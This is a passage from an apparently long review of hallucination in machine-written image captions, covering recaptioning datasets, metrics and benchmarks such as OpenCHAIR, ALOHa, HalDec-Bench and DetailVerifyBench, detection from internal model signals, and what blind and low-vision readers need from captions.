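*Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often both kinds of text mentioned objects absent from the image, using the same web images from Conceptual Captions and a set of Flickr photographs. OpenAI's GPT-4o listed the objects mentioned in each caption, then judged three times whether each was in the picture. The last column is approximate because it is the product of the previous two.

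| Text | Words | Objects mentioned | Share judged absent | Absent objects per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 10 | 2.1 | 18.8% | 0.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 118 | 6.5 | 17.0% | 1.1 |
| Share-Captioner | 154 | 6.5 | 19.7% | 1.3 |

An object mentioned in a machine caption was about as likely to be absent from the picture as one mentioned in web text. But machine captions mentioned three times as many objects, so they contained about three times as many absent ones per picture. The exact rates matter less than the comparison, because GPT-4o also makes mistakes and stronger captioners have appeared since.

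The count does not include phrases about mood, such as "a cozy atmosphere". Detailed machine captions do contain such claims. For example, a caption printed by Yu, Yang and colleagues describes a cat as having "a happy expression". None of the recaptioning papers described here reports how common these claims are. Recaptioning may well have replaced the web's praise and advertising with blander opinions, but these measurements do not show whether it has.

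To test whether the errors are passed on, Yu, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on each set of captions. They gave it 800 prompts that specified a colour, a position, a number of objects or some other feature, and had GPT-4o check the pictures. The generator followed 36.5% of the prompts after training on web text, 38.8% after LLaVA's captions and 41.5% after Share-Captioner's. Share-Captioner's captions produced the best generator even though they had the highest share of absent objects, so their extra detail seems to have outweighed the errors.

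They also tried giving less weight to words that a vision-language model would have predicted from the preceding text alone, since these are the most likely to come from a language prior. The success rate rose by 1.5 percentage points for both sets of machine captions. That is 12 prompts out of 800, which could be chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that generators inherit hallucinations, and it did not test captioners.

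### Telling the model not to guess

Newer vision-language models can follow instructions, so developers can ask them not to invent anything. Stone, Soltau and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind for a billion web images in *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024). They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash each image with its alt-text and the title of the web page. In the prompt, they told the model to use both texts as a guide, wrote "DO NOT make things up", and asked it to leave out anything it could not tell from the image with certainty.

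The prompt also gives the model a conflicting instruction, to repeat any brand name in the alt-text, although the image may not show the brand. In the printed examples, the model takes the names of a stadium in Nagpur and a valley in South Africa from the alt-text. The names are probably right, but the model could hardly have determined them with certainty from the image.

In a smaller test with 100 million images, Stone and colleagues generated captions without using the alt-text or page title, then trained a network on them to find images from descriptions. Its first result was correct for 31.5% of COCO captions, compared with 39.2% when the training captions drew on that web text. For longer, more detailed descriptions, the difference was one percentage point. The web text evidently helped the captioning model write more useful captions. The researchers say they revised the prompt to minimise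 hallucinations but do not report a hallucination rate, so it is unclear how well the revision worked.

### Captions more detailed than the model can see

Stone and colleagues illustrate their method with captions that Gemini wrote for pictures from CC12M. One caption describes the inside of a shrine, including a small metal bell hanging from the ceiling and what looks like an electrical box on the wall. The network they trained on Gemini's captions for their billion web images received each image at 256 by 256 pixels, a size at which a small bell may be a few grey pixels.

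Vision-language models typically pretrain on images 224 or 336 pixels wide, according to *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025). Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 336 reduces an object 60 pixels wide to about 5. A caption written from the full photograph can correctly mention the object, but a captioner trained on the smaller version has to predict the word from an image in which the object is no longer recognizable.

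For that captioner, the bell is like the general manager because the caption is true but the input does not show the bell. The captioner can therefore only learn that captions of shrines often mention bells. Accurate captions of visible objects can cause object hallucination in this way. Two 2024 papers, *Less is More* by Yue and colleagues and *Bridging the Visual Gap*, address this problem. Yue and colleagues argue that overly detailed training captions teach a model to keep writing after it has described everything it can make out.

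Longer captions are therefore not always better training data, even when every word is correct. The safe amount of detail depends on the model being trained on them, so a dataset published for general use cannot suit every model.

### Redrawing the image to check the caption

*RICO* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) checks a caption by having an image generator draw what it describes. GPT-4o then compares the drawing with the original image, lists the differences and corrects the caption. If the caption mentions a cake that was never there, the drawing will contain one, and if it leaves out the colour of a bus, the drawing may show the wrong colour. The researchers repeat the process once, because further rounds add little.

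They tested the results on CapsBench, which uses questions about the image to check a caption's accuracy and completeness, and on AMBER, the hallucination benchmark with a fixed list of objects. Higher scores are better on both.

| First caption written by | CapsBench, before and after | AMBER, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 29.5 → 53.1 | 44.7 → 59.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 42.0 → 59.0 | 59.7 → 62.2 |

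For Qwen2-VL, the stronger of the two captioners, the large gain on CapsBench and the small one on AMBER suggest that the corrections mostly added missing details. Part of the improvement comes from using GPT-4o, a better captioner than either. But the method also raised the CapsBench score of GPT-4o's own captions from 49.6 to 57.7, so the drawing seems to help.

In a comparison on 100 images, human revisions of Qwen2-VL's captions scored 51.0, and one round of RICO scored 54.1. The editors tended to overlook small details.

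Redrawing an image from its caption cannot expose most unsupported context. Given the caption "the new general manager of the team", an image generator will draw somebody in a suit, and the drawing will match the photograph. A drawing of a room with a "cosy atmosphere" will probably look much like the original too. The instructions also list "world knowledge" among the things GPT-4o should consider when it revises a caption, which may lead it to add names.

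The method of Lee and colleagues has the same limit, since it can check whether a man is in the image but not whether the caption gives his job title correctly. It runs three object detectors on the image and removes from the caption any object that none of them finds. A language model also suggests objects that often appear alongside those already mentioned, such as a lamp near a table, and the method adds them only if the detectors find them. This is a sensible use of the associations that made earlier captioners hallucinate, because the detectors now check each suggested object before it enters the caption.

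### Training captions in 2026

Machine-written captions are now a normal part of building image models. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of image generators, lists relabelling by vision-language models among the main causes of recent progress. Less is known about the leading commercial systems, and the survey calls its section on them "a speculative reading".

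*Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system for recognising and searching images and videos, trained on billions of Facebook and Instagram posts. An internal model wrote captions for some of the data. Training on these captions made search more accurate than training on users' own captions did, but it made the system worse at classifying videos. The researchers suspected that the cause was repetitive wording, which they found in about 3% of the video captions.

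Mishra and colleagues addressed the repetition with LaCLIP's method. A small language model rewrote each caption without seeing the video, following prompts such as one to rewrite it "vividly" in under thirty words. They report that this removed the repetition and made the captions more descriptive. The model started from a full description, so it was probably less prone to inventing details than LaCLIP's rewriter was with "Wedding Day Blackboard". But a prompt for vivid wording can still lead it to add details, and their description of this step doesn't mention checking the rewritten captions against the videos.

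## Detecting unsupported words in free-form captions, 2023–2026

The detailed captions that newer models write mention many things outside CHAIR's list of 80 object types. From 2023, researchers used language models to find the objects in a caption and decide whether the image contained them. By 2026 they were using vision-language models to check whole sentences against the image and mark the wrong words. These methods cover far more than CHAIR, but researchers still test them mainly on errors that a viewer can confirm by looking at the image. Whether an unsupported job title or opinion counts as an error depends on the instructions given to the annotators who labelled the test data.

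### OpenCHAIR: checking any object

Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, introduced OpenCHAIR, a version of CHAIR without a fixed list. CHAIR relies on people having labelled the objects in each photograph. Ben-Kish and colleagues avoided this by starting with captions and generating the pictures from them:

1. Llama 2, an open language model, writes new captions in COCO's style but with rarer objects, such as a corkscrew or a tricycle.
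2. An image generator draws each caption. The researchers then removed the 3% of pairs that were faulty.
3. The captioner being tested describes each picture.
4. A program picks out the nouns in the description that name concrete things.
5. A language model receives the original caption and one of these nouns, and answers whether the image contains that object.

The hallucination rate is the number of "no" answers divided by the total number of "yes" and "no" answers. The program ignores other answers, which occur for fewer than 2% of objects.

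If the original caption was "a child with a trumpet on a beach" and the captioner writes "a man playing a guitar on a beach", the language model should output "no" for the man, "no" for the guitar and "yes" for the beach, which gives a rate of 2/3, or 67%. CHAIR would count no errors in this caption, because guitars and beaches are not on its list and it treats "man" and "child" as the same type of object.

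OpenCHAIR covers about 2,400 object types, 22% of which appear only once. To test its accuracy, Ben-Kish and colleagues manually checked 428 decisions for each of four captioners, and did the same for CHAIR on COCO photographs. The table totals their results.

| | OpenCHAIR | CHAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated objects that the metric caught | 197 of 199 | 31 of 45 |
| Real objects that it wrongly counted as hallucinated | 167 of 1,513 | 8 of 1,667 |

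They summarise these results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated objects caught and the share of real objects accepted. OpenCHAIR scored at least 0.93 for every captioner, while CHAIR never exceeded 0.90. But of the 364 objects that OpenCHAIR counted as hallucinated, 167 (46%) were in the picture, a weakness that balanced accuracy doesn't show. An image generator adds details that its caption doesn't mention, and OpenCHAIR penalises a captioner that correctly describes them. In this sample, OpenCHAIR would report a hallucination rate of 21% when the true rate was 12%. It is therefore better for comparing captioners than for estimating how often they hallucinate, and even a comparison may be unfair to a captioner that correctly describes more details.

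### MOCHa: training against contradictions

Ben-Kish and colleagues also developed MOCHa, a method for training captioners to hallucinate less. It works like training for CIDEr but uses a different score. For a generated caption $\hat{c}$, a human reference $c$ and an image $i$, the score is

$$r = \alpha\, r_f(\hat{c}, c) + (1-\alpha)\, r_a(\hat{c}, c) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat{c} \mid i)}{\pi_0(\hat{c} \mid i)}$$

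The fidelity term is $r_f = 1 - 2p$, where $p$ is the probability that the caption contradicts the reference, as estimated by a language model trained to compare statements. A caption with $p = 0.9$ gets −0.8, and one with $p = 0.05$ gets 0.9. The adequacy term $r_a$, a version of BERTScore, rewards captions that convey the same content as the reference. The last term penalises the captioner for moving too far from its original probabilities $\pi_0$. Ben-Kish and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives fidelity and adequacy equal weight.

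The table compares MOCHa with TLC-A, an earlier method that chooses between candidate captions based on the model's confidence in COCO's object words. All three rows are for BLIP Large.

| Method | OpenCHAIR rate | Captions with an absent object (CHAIR) | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19.2% | 3.5% | 138.4 |
| TLC-A | 19.2% | 2.8% | 137.4 |
| MOCHa | 18.3% | 3.1% | 139.6 |

TLC-A reduced hallucination of the objects on CHAIR's list but did not change it across OpenCHAIR's wider range of objects. MOCHa reduced hallucination on both benchmarks, by less than one percentage point each. For the stronger BLIP-2 model, MOCHa lowered the OpenCHAIR hallucination rate from 17.0% to 16.6%.

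The fidelity term penalises captions that contradict the reference, but unsupported context often doesn't contradict it. For example, "the new general manager of the team" is consistent with the reference "a man in a suit". In an experiment without the adequacy term, the captioner produced "Spectators could enjoy the old fashions of the fifties" for a photograph of an old car, and "That are some very nice people who are very fun to view them" for people at a festival. With the term restored, the caption for the car was "A vintage car parked on a field next to people". Without the term, the share of captions in which CHAIR found absent objects fell from 3.5% to 2.3%, so a captioner can apparently name fewer absent objects while making more claims that no reference could contradict, though two examples can't show how common such claims were.

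### ALOHa: scoring each object by similarity

OpenCHAIR needs its own generated pictures. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, designed a metric for any image that already has reference captions. It gives each object in a new caption a score from 0 to 1, where a low score suggests a hallucination:

1. ChatGPT lists the visible objects in the caption, with their adjectives, and does the same for the references. An object detector adds whatever it finds in the image to the reference list.
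2. A program adds a plain version of each reference object, so "white shirt" also becomes "shirt". A caption that mentions only a shirt then loses nothing, while one that mentions a purple shirt does. The program also drops objects that the caption describes as merely possible. For "a fork or knife", it tries both and keeps the better result.
3. Another network turns each phrase into a list of numbers and measures how similar the phrases are in meaning.
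4. The program pairs caption objects with reference objects, using each at most once, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Each object's score is its similarity to its partner, and the caption's score is the lowest of these.

For example, suppose a caption mentions a mother and a wolf, and the references mention a person and a dog. The similarities might be:

| | person | dog |
|---|---|---|
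| mother | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| wolf | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Pairing "mother" with "person" and "wolf" with "dog" gives a total of 1.1, while the other pairing gives 0.5. The program uses the first pairing, so "mother" scores 0.5, "wolf" scores 0.6, and the whole caption scores 0.5.

One captioning model called a woman a mother, although nothing in the photograph showed that she was one. CHAIR counts "mother" as a synonym for "person", so it didn't flag the word, whereas ALOHa gave it a borderline score of 0.5. ALOHa can therefore catch some unsupported context, as long as a noun expresses it. But it gave a lower score, 0.45, to "cloudy sky" in a caption that described the sky correctly, because the reference captions didn't mention clouds. Any threshold that rejected "mother" would also reject "cloudy sky".

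Petryk and colleagues tested ALOHa on HAT, a set of 490 machine captions for COCO photographs in which trained annotators marked every unsupported word. They first tried crowd workers, but the quality of the annotations was too low. The table gives the share of faulty captions in which each metric correctly identified a hallucinated object. The other two tests use human captions in which a program swapped one object for another.

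| Test | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| HAT | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| COCO captions with a swapped object | 79.0% | 40.0% |
| nocaps captions with a swapped object | 14.4% | 45.2% |

CHAIR did better on the swapped COCO objects because they came from its own list, while ALOHa did better on nocaps, which includes many objects outside that list. ALOHa's score on HAT is low partly because HAT also includes wrong verbs, numbers and relations, which neither metric can detect. On the simpler task of deciding whether a HAT caption contained any error, ALOHa did about as well as a version of CLIPScore that also uses reference captions.

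### Which claims annotators count as errors

To label HAT, Petryk and colleagues told annotators to mark any content word that the image does not necessarily support, even if they could not tell whether the word was correct. If a photograph shows only the back of a child's head, the annotator must mark "smiling", although the child may well be smiling.

Other datasets use different rules. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* describes SHEEP, a set of 20,000 answers to questions about images, in which annotators marked facts they could not verify from the picture. For example, they had to mark "teacher" unless the image made the man's job very clear, such as by showing him in front of a class. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had annotators label each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown. The "unknown" label covers sentences about objects too small to recognise and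 things a picture can't show, such as a smell. The researchers left these sentences out of their tests.

The choice of rule can change the error count of a single caption from one to four. For example, a photograph shows a man in a dark suit in front of a plain wall, with both hands empty, and the caption is "The new general manager, in a stylish suit, holds a microphone in Paris." The last column gives the count if the caption did not mention the microphone.

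| Rule | Claims that count as errors | Errors | Errors without the microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions only | microphone | 1 | 0 |
| HAT | manager, stylish, microphone, Paris | 4 | 3 |
| SHEEP | manager, microphone, Paris | 3 | 2 |
| HalDec-Bench | the whole sentence | 1 | left out as unknown |

This is one reading of the written instructions, and real annotators might differ. SHEEP's instructions don't mention opinions, so some annotators might also mark "stylish" as going beyond the image. If the Eiffel Tower were visible through a window, annotators would accept "Paris", and the count would fall by one.

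If a captioner replaced every visible mistake with an unverifiable claim, the contradiction rule would no longer detect any hallucinations, and HalDec-Bench's rule would exclude many of the captioner's sentences from the test. Only the other two rules would count the new claims.

ALOHa and SHEEP also treat cautious wording differently. ALOHa ignores an object that the caption calls possible, so a captioner could avoid a penalty by writing "possibly a microphone". SHEEP's annotators had to judge the claim that followed a phrase such as "it looks like". SHEEP's rule seems better for readers, who would otherwise get guesses prefaced with "possibly", but it gives the captioner no credit for admitting doubt.

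Even with the same instructions, SHEEP's annotators often disagreed. For a random sample of model output, their agreement on whether an answer contained any hallucination was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so two annotators gave different verdicts about 30% of the time. On 1,600 answers with errors that people had invented on purpose, agreement rose to 0.57, and two annotators differed about 21% of the time.

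These human-written answers were meant to create a test that would not go out of date when the models changed. The writers had to make every mistake discoverable from the image, without an internet search, and they chose from four types: something invented, something misdescribed, misread text and a wrong count. So although SHEEP's rule for annotators covers unsupported context, its human-written part probably contains little of it.

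The researchers also used a different definition when they had a vision-language model, Gemma 3, label the answers. Its prompt defined hallucinations as statements that contradict the image, although one of the listed types also included actions that the image did not support. Gemma's label matched at least one annotator's for 66% of the human-written answers, and for 46% to 57% of the answers from each of five models. Some of the mismatches may come from the difference in definitions.

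### HalDec-Bench: rating one sentence at a time

HalDec-Bench tests how well vision-language models detect errors in captions written by other models. For the main test, Saito and colleagues selected 2,000 varied images from COCO and CC12M and had a range of models describe them. Crowd workers labelled each sentence, and reviewers checked the labels. The benchmark contains about 87,500 correct sentences and 16,800 incorrect ones, including those from a smaller part based on generated images.

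The detector receives an image and one sentence and rates how well they match from 0 to 100. The score is the probability that a correct sentence gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, so random guessing scores 50%. The columns below show results for captions by different models, from the older ShareGPT to Gemini 3 Pro.

| Detector | ShareGPT | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Average, eight captioners |
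|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 53.5 | 52.5 | 50.1 | 52.0 | 52.6 |
| Llama 4 (400B) | 81.1 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 |

BLIP, an older model, and a CLIP-style network trained to recognize how objects relate to each other both detected errors little better than chance. The best detectors did well on weak captioners but much worse on strong ones. About 27% of ShareGPT's sentences contained an error, compared with about 6.5% for the best captioners, whose errors tended to be subtle. Annotator mistakes, which matter more when real errors are rare, may also explain some of the low scores.

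GPT-5 mini scored 69.7 on GPT-4o's captions but did better on older tests, scoring 94.6 on COCO captions with a swapped object and 84.6 on HAT. A swapped object in a short sentence is evidently much easier to notice than the mistakes a good captioner makes by itself.

Saito and colleagues found several patterns in what the detectors missed:

- **Direction and number:** detectors gave their highest ratings to incorrect sentences about which way something faced or how many there were.
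- **Their own mistakes:** GPT-4o, Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did poorly on captions they had written themselves. Gemini's case is less clear, because no detector scored above 62.2 on its captions.
- **Opening sentences:** detectors gave higher ratings to sentences from the start of a caption, whether or not they were correct. They received each sentence separately, so they must have reacted to its content or style. Opening sentences are often general overviews.

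Another experiment suggests why errors are hard to notice. Saito and colleagues paired sentences with random images and measured the probability Llama 4 assigned to each sentence. Incorrect sentences received a higher probability than correct ones. They were more typical as text, as one would expect if captioners fill gaps with whatever usually comes next. Llama 4 was still fairly good at detecting errors, so it must also have used the captioned image.

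Detectors were also bad at finding the wrong words within a sentence. Even when told that the sentence contained a hallucination, the best model scored only 24.2% on average. Averaging two models' ratings usually improved detection of faulty sentences, but the best pair tested raised the top score for Gemini 3 Pro's captions to only 57.9.

HalDec-Bench has no category for context or opinion. A sentence that calls a man a manager could enter the test if an annotator judged it incorrect, but annotators following the rules would normally label it "unknown". A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can check visible details, but very little evidence that it can recognise an unsupported job title.

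### DetailVerifyBench: finding the wrong words

In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They had Gemini 3 Pro write captions averaging over 200 words for 1,000 images, divided equally among software screens, nature photographs, charts, film stills and posters. Annotators corrected the factual errors while changing as few words as possible, and a program compared the two versions to find the wrong words. The share of captions with at least one error ranged from 26% for nature photographs to 90% for posters.

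The annotation company charged 17 yuan for a caption with errors and 12 for a correct one, to reward careful checking. The price difference could also have encouraged doubtful corrections, although the researchers required annotators to check each other's work and returned any batch that fell below 97% accuracy.

A detector must copy the caption exactly and put tags around the wrong words. It is scored by F1 over individual words. Wang and colleagues made a second version of the test by inserting errors into the corrected captions. One language model changed some of the facts, and another tried to spot the changes without seeing the picture. The researchers kept only the changes that the second model missed after two rounds.

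| Detector | F1, Gemini's own errors | F1, inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

All the models scored very badly on real errors, partly because F1 penalises detectors that tag too many words. If the only mistake is "left" instead of "right" and the detector tags "to the left of the door", five of the six tagged words count as false positives, and the F1 is just 0.29. But over-tagging can't explain most of the result, because the best model also missed most of the wrong words, tagging only 16% of them.

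Detectors were best at finding misread text, where the top model tagged 40% of the wrong words. Errors about the relative positions of objects were common but much harder to find, and no model tagged more than 16% of the wrong words. In one caption for a Mac screen, Gemini mentioned a Safari icon that wasn't in the image, placing it in the row of icons where it usually appears. Most detectors accepted this, probably because they had learned the same association.

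Inserted errors were far easier to find than real ones, despite the attempt to remove obvious insertions. The models ranked in a similar order on both versions, so inserted errors are useful for comparing detectors with little effort. However, results on inserted errors greatly overestimate how many real errors a detector will find.

These tests show that a model can be one of the best of its time at describing images and still miss most of the errors in a long caption. Stronger models have appeared since then and may well do better.

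To avoid the kinds of claim that are hardest to judge, Wang and colleagues prompted Gemini for verifiable visual facts rather than interpretations, such as the emotional atmosphere of a scene or what might happen next. This makes the labels more reliable, but it means the test can't show whether a detector would catch "a cosy atmosphere" or a guess about the plot of a film.

### Signals from inside the captioner

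A separate detector has to process the image again, which takes time and money. A cheaper approach uses measurements already available while the captioner writes. Chen and colleagues tested seven such methods on six open vision-language models. Each method gives every object word a suspicion score, and the table shows the probability that an invented object scores higher than a real one, which would be 50% with guessing.

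| What the method uses | Average score |
|---|---|
| how improbable the captioner found the word | 70.3 |
| how well the encoded image alone predicts the object | 76.2 |
| attention from the word to the image | 81.3 |
| attention from the word to earlier words in the caption | 81.2 |
| the word's position, as a share of the caption's length | 80.5 |

The last row is a baseline that Chen and colleagues added. It uses neither the picture nor the meaning of the caption, yet it did almost as well as the best methods. Chen and colleagues suspected that some methods were mainly detecting that a word came late in the caption.

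To test this, they deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it closer to the start. For comparison, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which removed their meaning but kept the object in place. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for 93% of the fall in suspicion for the method based on attention to the image, and 98% for the method based on attention to earlier words.

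A further test kept the original captions but gave the model a blank grey image. A method that depends on the picture should fail here because it has nothing to check the objects against. The two attention methods worked about as well as before. The methods based on word probability and on the encoded image fell to chance level or below, so they had been using the picture.

The attention methods performed little better than chance when LLaVA described the least obvious objects first, an unusual order that an application for blind users might require.

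The weaker methods still helped when combined. On a measure that gives more weight to finding the rare invented objects, position alone scored 0.51 for LLaVA, and position combined with all seven methods scored 0.71. Word probabilities improved the result even when added to all the other methods.

The SHEEP researchers tested a similar approach on text written by a different model or a person. They fed the text through LLaVA-NeXT and trained a small classifier on its internal measurements. In the human-written answers, the classifier marked 85% of the hallucinated words or word pieces, but only 26% of everything it marked was hallucinated. If a system used it to highlight doubtful words for readers, about three out of four highlights would be wrong.

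Chen and colleagues used CHAIR's labels, so their results apply only to objects. The same signals probably would not detect a guess about someone's job, because training can make the job title probable and the encoded image may even help predict it.

### Yes-or-no questions and free captions

A yes-or-no test such as POPE is easy to score, but it does not evaluate captions. It measures whether a model can reject an object named in a question, while a captioner has to choose what to mention. The test also covers only the objects its designers thought to ask about.

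The difference can be very large, as Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found in *Did I See It or Think It?*. They changed the internal state of a vision-language model, Gemma 3 27B, as if it had detected an object that was not in the photograph. To get a direction for "pizza", for example, they recorded the model's internal numbers for a picture of a pizza and subtracted the average for pictures of many different things. They then added this direction while the model processed another photograph:

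$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \hat{v}$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers representing one part of the image at a given network layer, $\hat{v}$ is the direction for the object, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the added numbers are 20% as large as the original ones. With this change, the model described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

The main test used 108 COCO photographs. For each one, the researchers added an object that was not in it, then either asked whether the object was there or requested a one-sentence caption.

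| | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers that the absent object is there | 7% | 12–19% |
| Caption mentions the absent object | 0% | up to 87% |

The problem would seem slight from the yes-or-no answers alone, but most of the captions were wrong. The small rise in "yes" answers had little to do with the particular object, because adding a random direction or a different object had a similar effect. The change in the captions was much more specific to the object, and none mentioned it after either of those additions. The model also answered "yes" for 96% of the photographs when asked about an object that was there, so it had not simply stopped giving useful answers.

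The 87% is the highest of several results. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made the change while the model was writing instead of while it was processing the image, 5% of captions mentioned the object with a change of the same strength, and 42% did with one twice as strong. They tested one model and the interference was artificial, so the study shows that a model can reject an object when asked about it and still put it in a caption, but not how often this happens in normal use.

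Gregor Geigle, Radu Timofte and Goran Glavaš made a related criticism in 2024, in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* Earlier studies had reported that models hallucinated less after being trained to link words to particular regions of an image. But those studies measured hallucination by asking models questions about COCO images, which developers also used widely for training. When Geigle and colleagues measured hallucination in free-form captions, training models to link words to regions made little or no difference.

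## What readers need from a caption, and when context belongs in it

It makes sense to count a stranger's job title in a caption as an error when the model receives only the picture. But people who cannot see a picture often want to know who is in it, where those people are and what is happening. Studies of blind and low-vision readers give equally good reasons to keep guesses out of captions and to include context that comes from a source.

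### How blind readers respond to wrong captions

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016) gave six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with pictures captioned by Microsoft's software. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that this could happen, and the software added phrases such as "I'm not really confident".

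Participants mostly believed the captions anyway, and invented explanations when a caption did not fit its tweet. In one tweet, the *New York Times* asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The picture showed two copies of the statue of David, one with an arm around the other, but the software described a person with a tennis racquet. One participant decided the story was about a tennis player who might be gay. Another participant was given a photograph of Hillary Clinton walking onto a stage, which the software described as a man on a skateboard. She had said she trusted captions only half the time, but she would probably have retweeted the photograph as a skateboarding picture, and expected her friends would have taken it as a political endorsement.

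MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired Twitter users. Some read captions that stressed the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), while others read captions that stressed the chance of error ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong").

| Average rating | Stressing the chance of being right | Stressing the chance of error |
|---|---|---|
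| Trust in captions that did not fit the tweet (three-point scale) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Helpfulness of those captions (five-point scale) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Helpfulness of captions that fitted the tweet (five-point scale) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The differences are small, but MacLeod and colleagues reasonably recommend the more cautious wording. However, that wording didn't change how much people trusted captions that fitted their tweets, and some of those captions were wrong too. One called two otters a bear, and another called pasta with pesto a plate of food with broccoli. A guess about context usually fits the page, so cautious wording probably wouldn't help readers notice when the guess is wrong.

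Salisbury and Morris (2018) found in *Evaluating and Complementing Vision-to-Language Technology for People who are Blind* that poor machine captions often hindered blind people's understanding so much that even a clarifying conversation with a sighted assistant could not correct their misunderstanding.

### Subtler errors in newer models

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 20 blind and low-vision people use an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. Its descriptions of their photographs averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 for an older captioning model in an earlier study. But 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong. Many of the errors were hard to notice, such as giving a medication dose as 100mg instead of 200mg. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at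 3.76 out of 5 on average.

Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people for *It's trained by non-disabled people*. More than half said they asked a sighted person to verify a product caption "rarely" or less. The researchers then tested four models on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind people. They counted a caption as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety.

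| Model | Clear photographs | Photographs with a flaw, such as blur | Photographs with several flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

These figures do not give a hallucination rate, because a caption also failed if it left out the brand or flavour. But many of the printed failures contain invented details. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup. For a badly framed pack of Sprite Zero, three models wrote Pepsi and the fourth wrote Dr Pepper. Newer models may do better, but this is the same kind of guessing as in the general manager example. Wrong guesses can have serious consequences. One survey respondent's app identified canned pears as peaches, to which the respondent's husband is severely allergic.

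Leaving out the brand would avoid the false claim, but the brand is often what the reader wanted. Garg and colleagues' respondents said missing information was the most frequent fault in product captions. It is better to tell the reader what the photograph doesn't show. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) describes a system that uses blind people's past questions to predict what a reader will ask. Its description of one product stated that no nutritional information was visible, which anticipated a question about sodium. The system's descriptions answered the user's question in 70 of 92 cases. Evaluators preferred them to ordinary descriptions in 50 of the 92, a margin that could be due to chance.

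### Text that replaces an image and text that adds to it

Kreiss, Fang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Concadia* that researchers use "caption" both for descriptions, which replace an image, and for captions in a narrower sense, which add to it. For example, one picture on Wikipedia's page about bananas has the description "Grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas" and a caption explaining that Cavendish bananas are the main variety sold on the world market.

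Researchers collected 96,918 Wikipedia images that each had both a description and a caption, and tested how the two kinds of text differ with 277 crowd workers. Each worker saw images with a description or a caption, written by a person or a model. Workers rated descriptions higher for helping somebody imagine the picture, and captions higher for how much they learned that they could not have learned from the image.

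Giving a model the paragraph next to an image helped more with captions than with descriptions. For one model, CIDEr (multiplied by 100) rose from 10 to 15 for captions and from 21 to 23 for descriptions. A paragraph from another image's page did not help. This suggests that the page contains some of the context a captioner would otherwise have to guess.

Kreiss and colleagues allow for context in descriptions as well as in captions. They cite evidence from blind readers that a description of politicians in a news photograph should name them and say what they are doing. A sighted reader would often recognise the politicians, so a description that stands in for the photograph but omits their names loses part of what the photograph conveyed.

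### What readers value when they know the page

An accurate description can still be of little use on a particular page. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, give the example of a park with a gazebo and a sculpture. A detailed description of the gazebo is helpful in an article about gazebos but not in one about sculpture.

To test how much context matters, researchers placed 18 images in different Wikipedia articles and had people write descriptions for each combination. Sixteen blind or low-vision people then rated 68 of the descriptions after reading the article. Two qualities predicted their overall ratings about equally well: how easily they could imagine the picture, and how relevant the details were to the article. Sighted raters showed the same pattern, but they did not share the blind and low-vision raters' tendency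 to prefer longer descriptions.

CLIPScore does not use the page, and its scores had almost no relation to these ratings. It could distinguish a true description from one written for another image, but not a useful description from a useless one. Kreiss and colleagues tried adding the page to the score. If $d$, $v$ and $p$ are CLIP's lists of numbers for the description, the image and the article text, each scaled to length 1, the new score is

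$$d \cdot p + d \cdot \frac{v - p}{\lVert v - p \rVert}$$

The first term rewards a description for resembling the article, and the second for covering what the image adds to the article. Without the division, the two terms would add up to the original score.

| Raters | Correlation with CLIPScore | Correlation with the page added |
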